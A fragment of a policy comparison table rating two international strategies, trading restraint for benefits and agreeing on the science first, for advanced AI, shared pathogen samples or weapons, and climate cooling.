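| Trade restraint for benefits | Leaders can safely share something that others value more than the dangerous technology | Partly, for countries without advanced AI; fails between the leaders | Partly, for sharing samples and vaccines; fails for secret weapons | Doubtful, because cooling is itself the benefit |
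| Agree on the science first | Open evidence, and an assessment that keeps up with events | Weakly | Partly, because some details are unsafe to publish | Holds for much of the physics, but governments disagree on whether to assess it |
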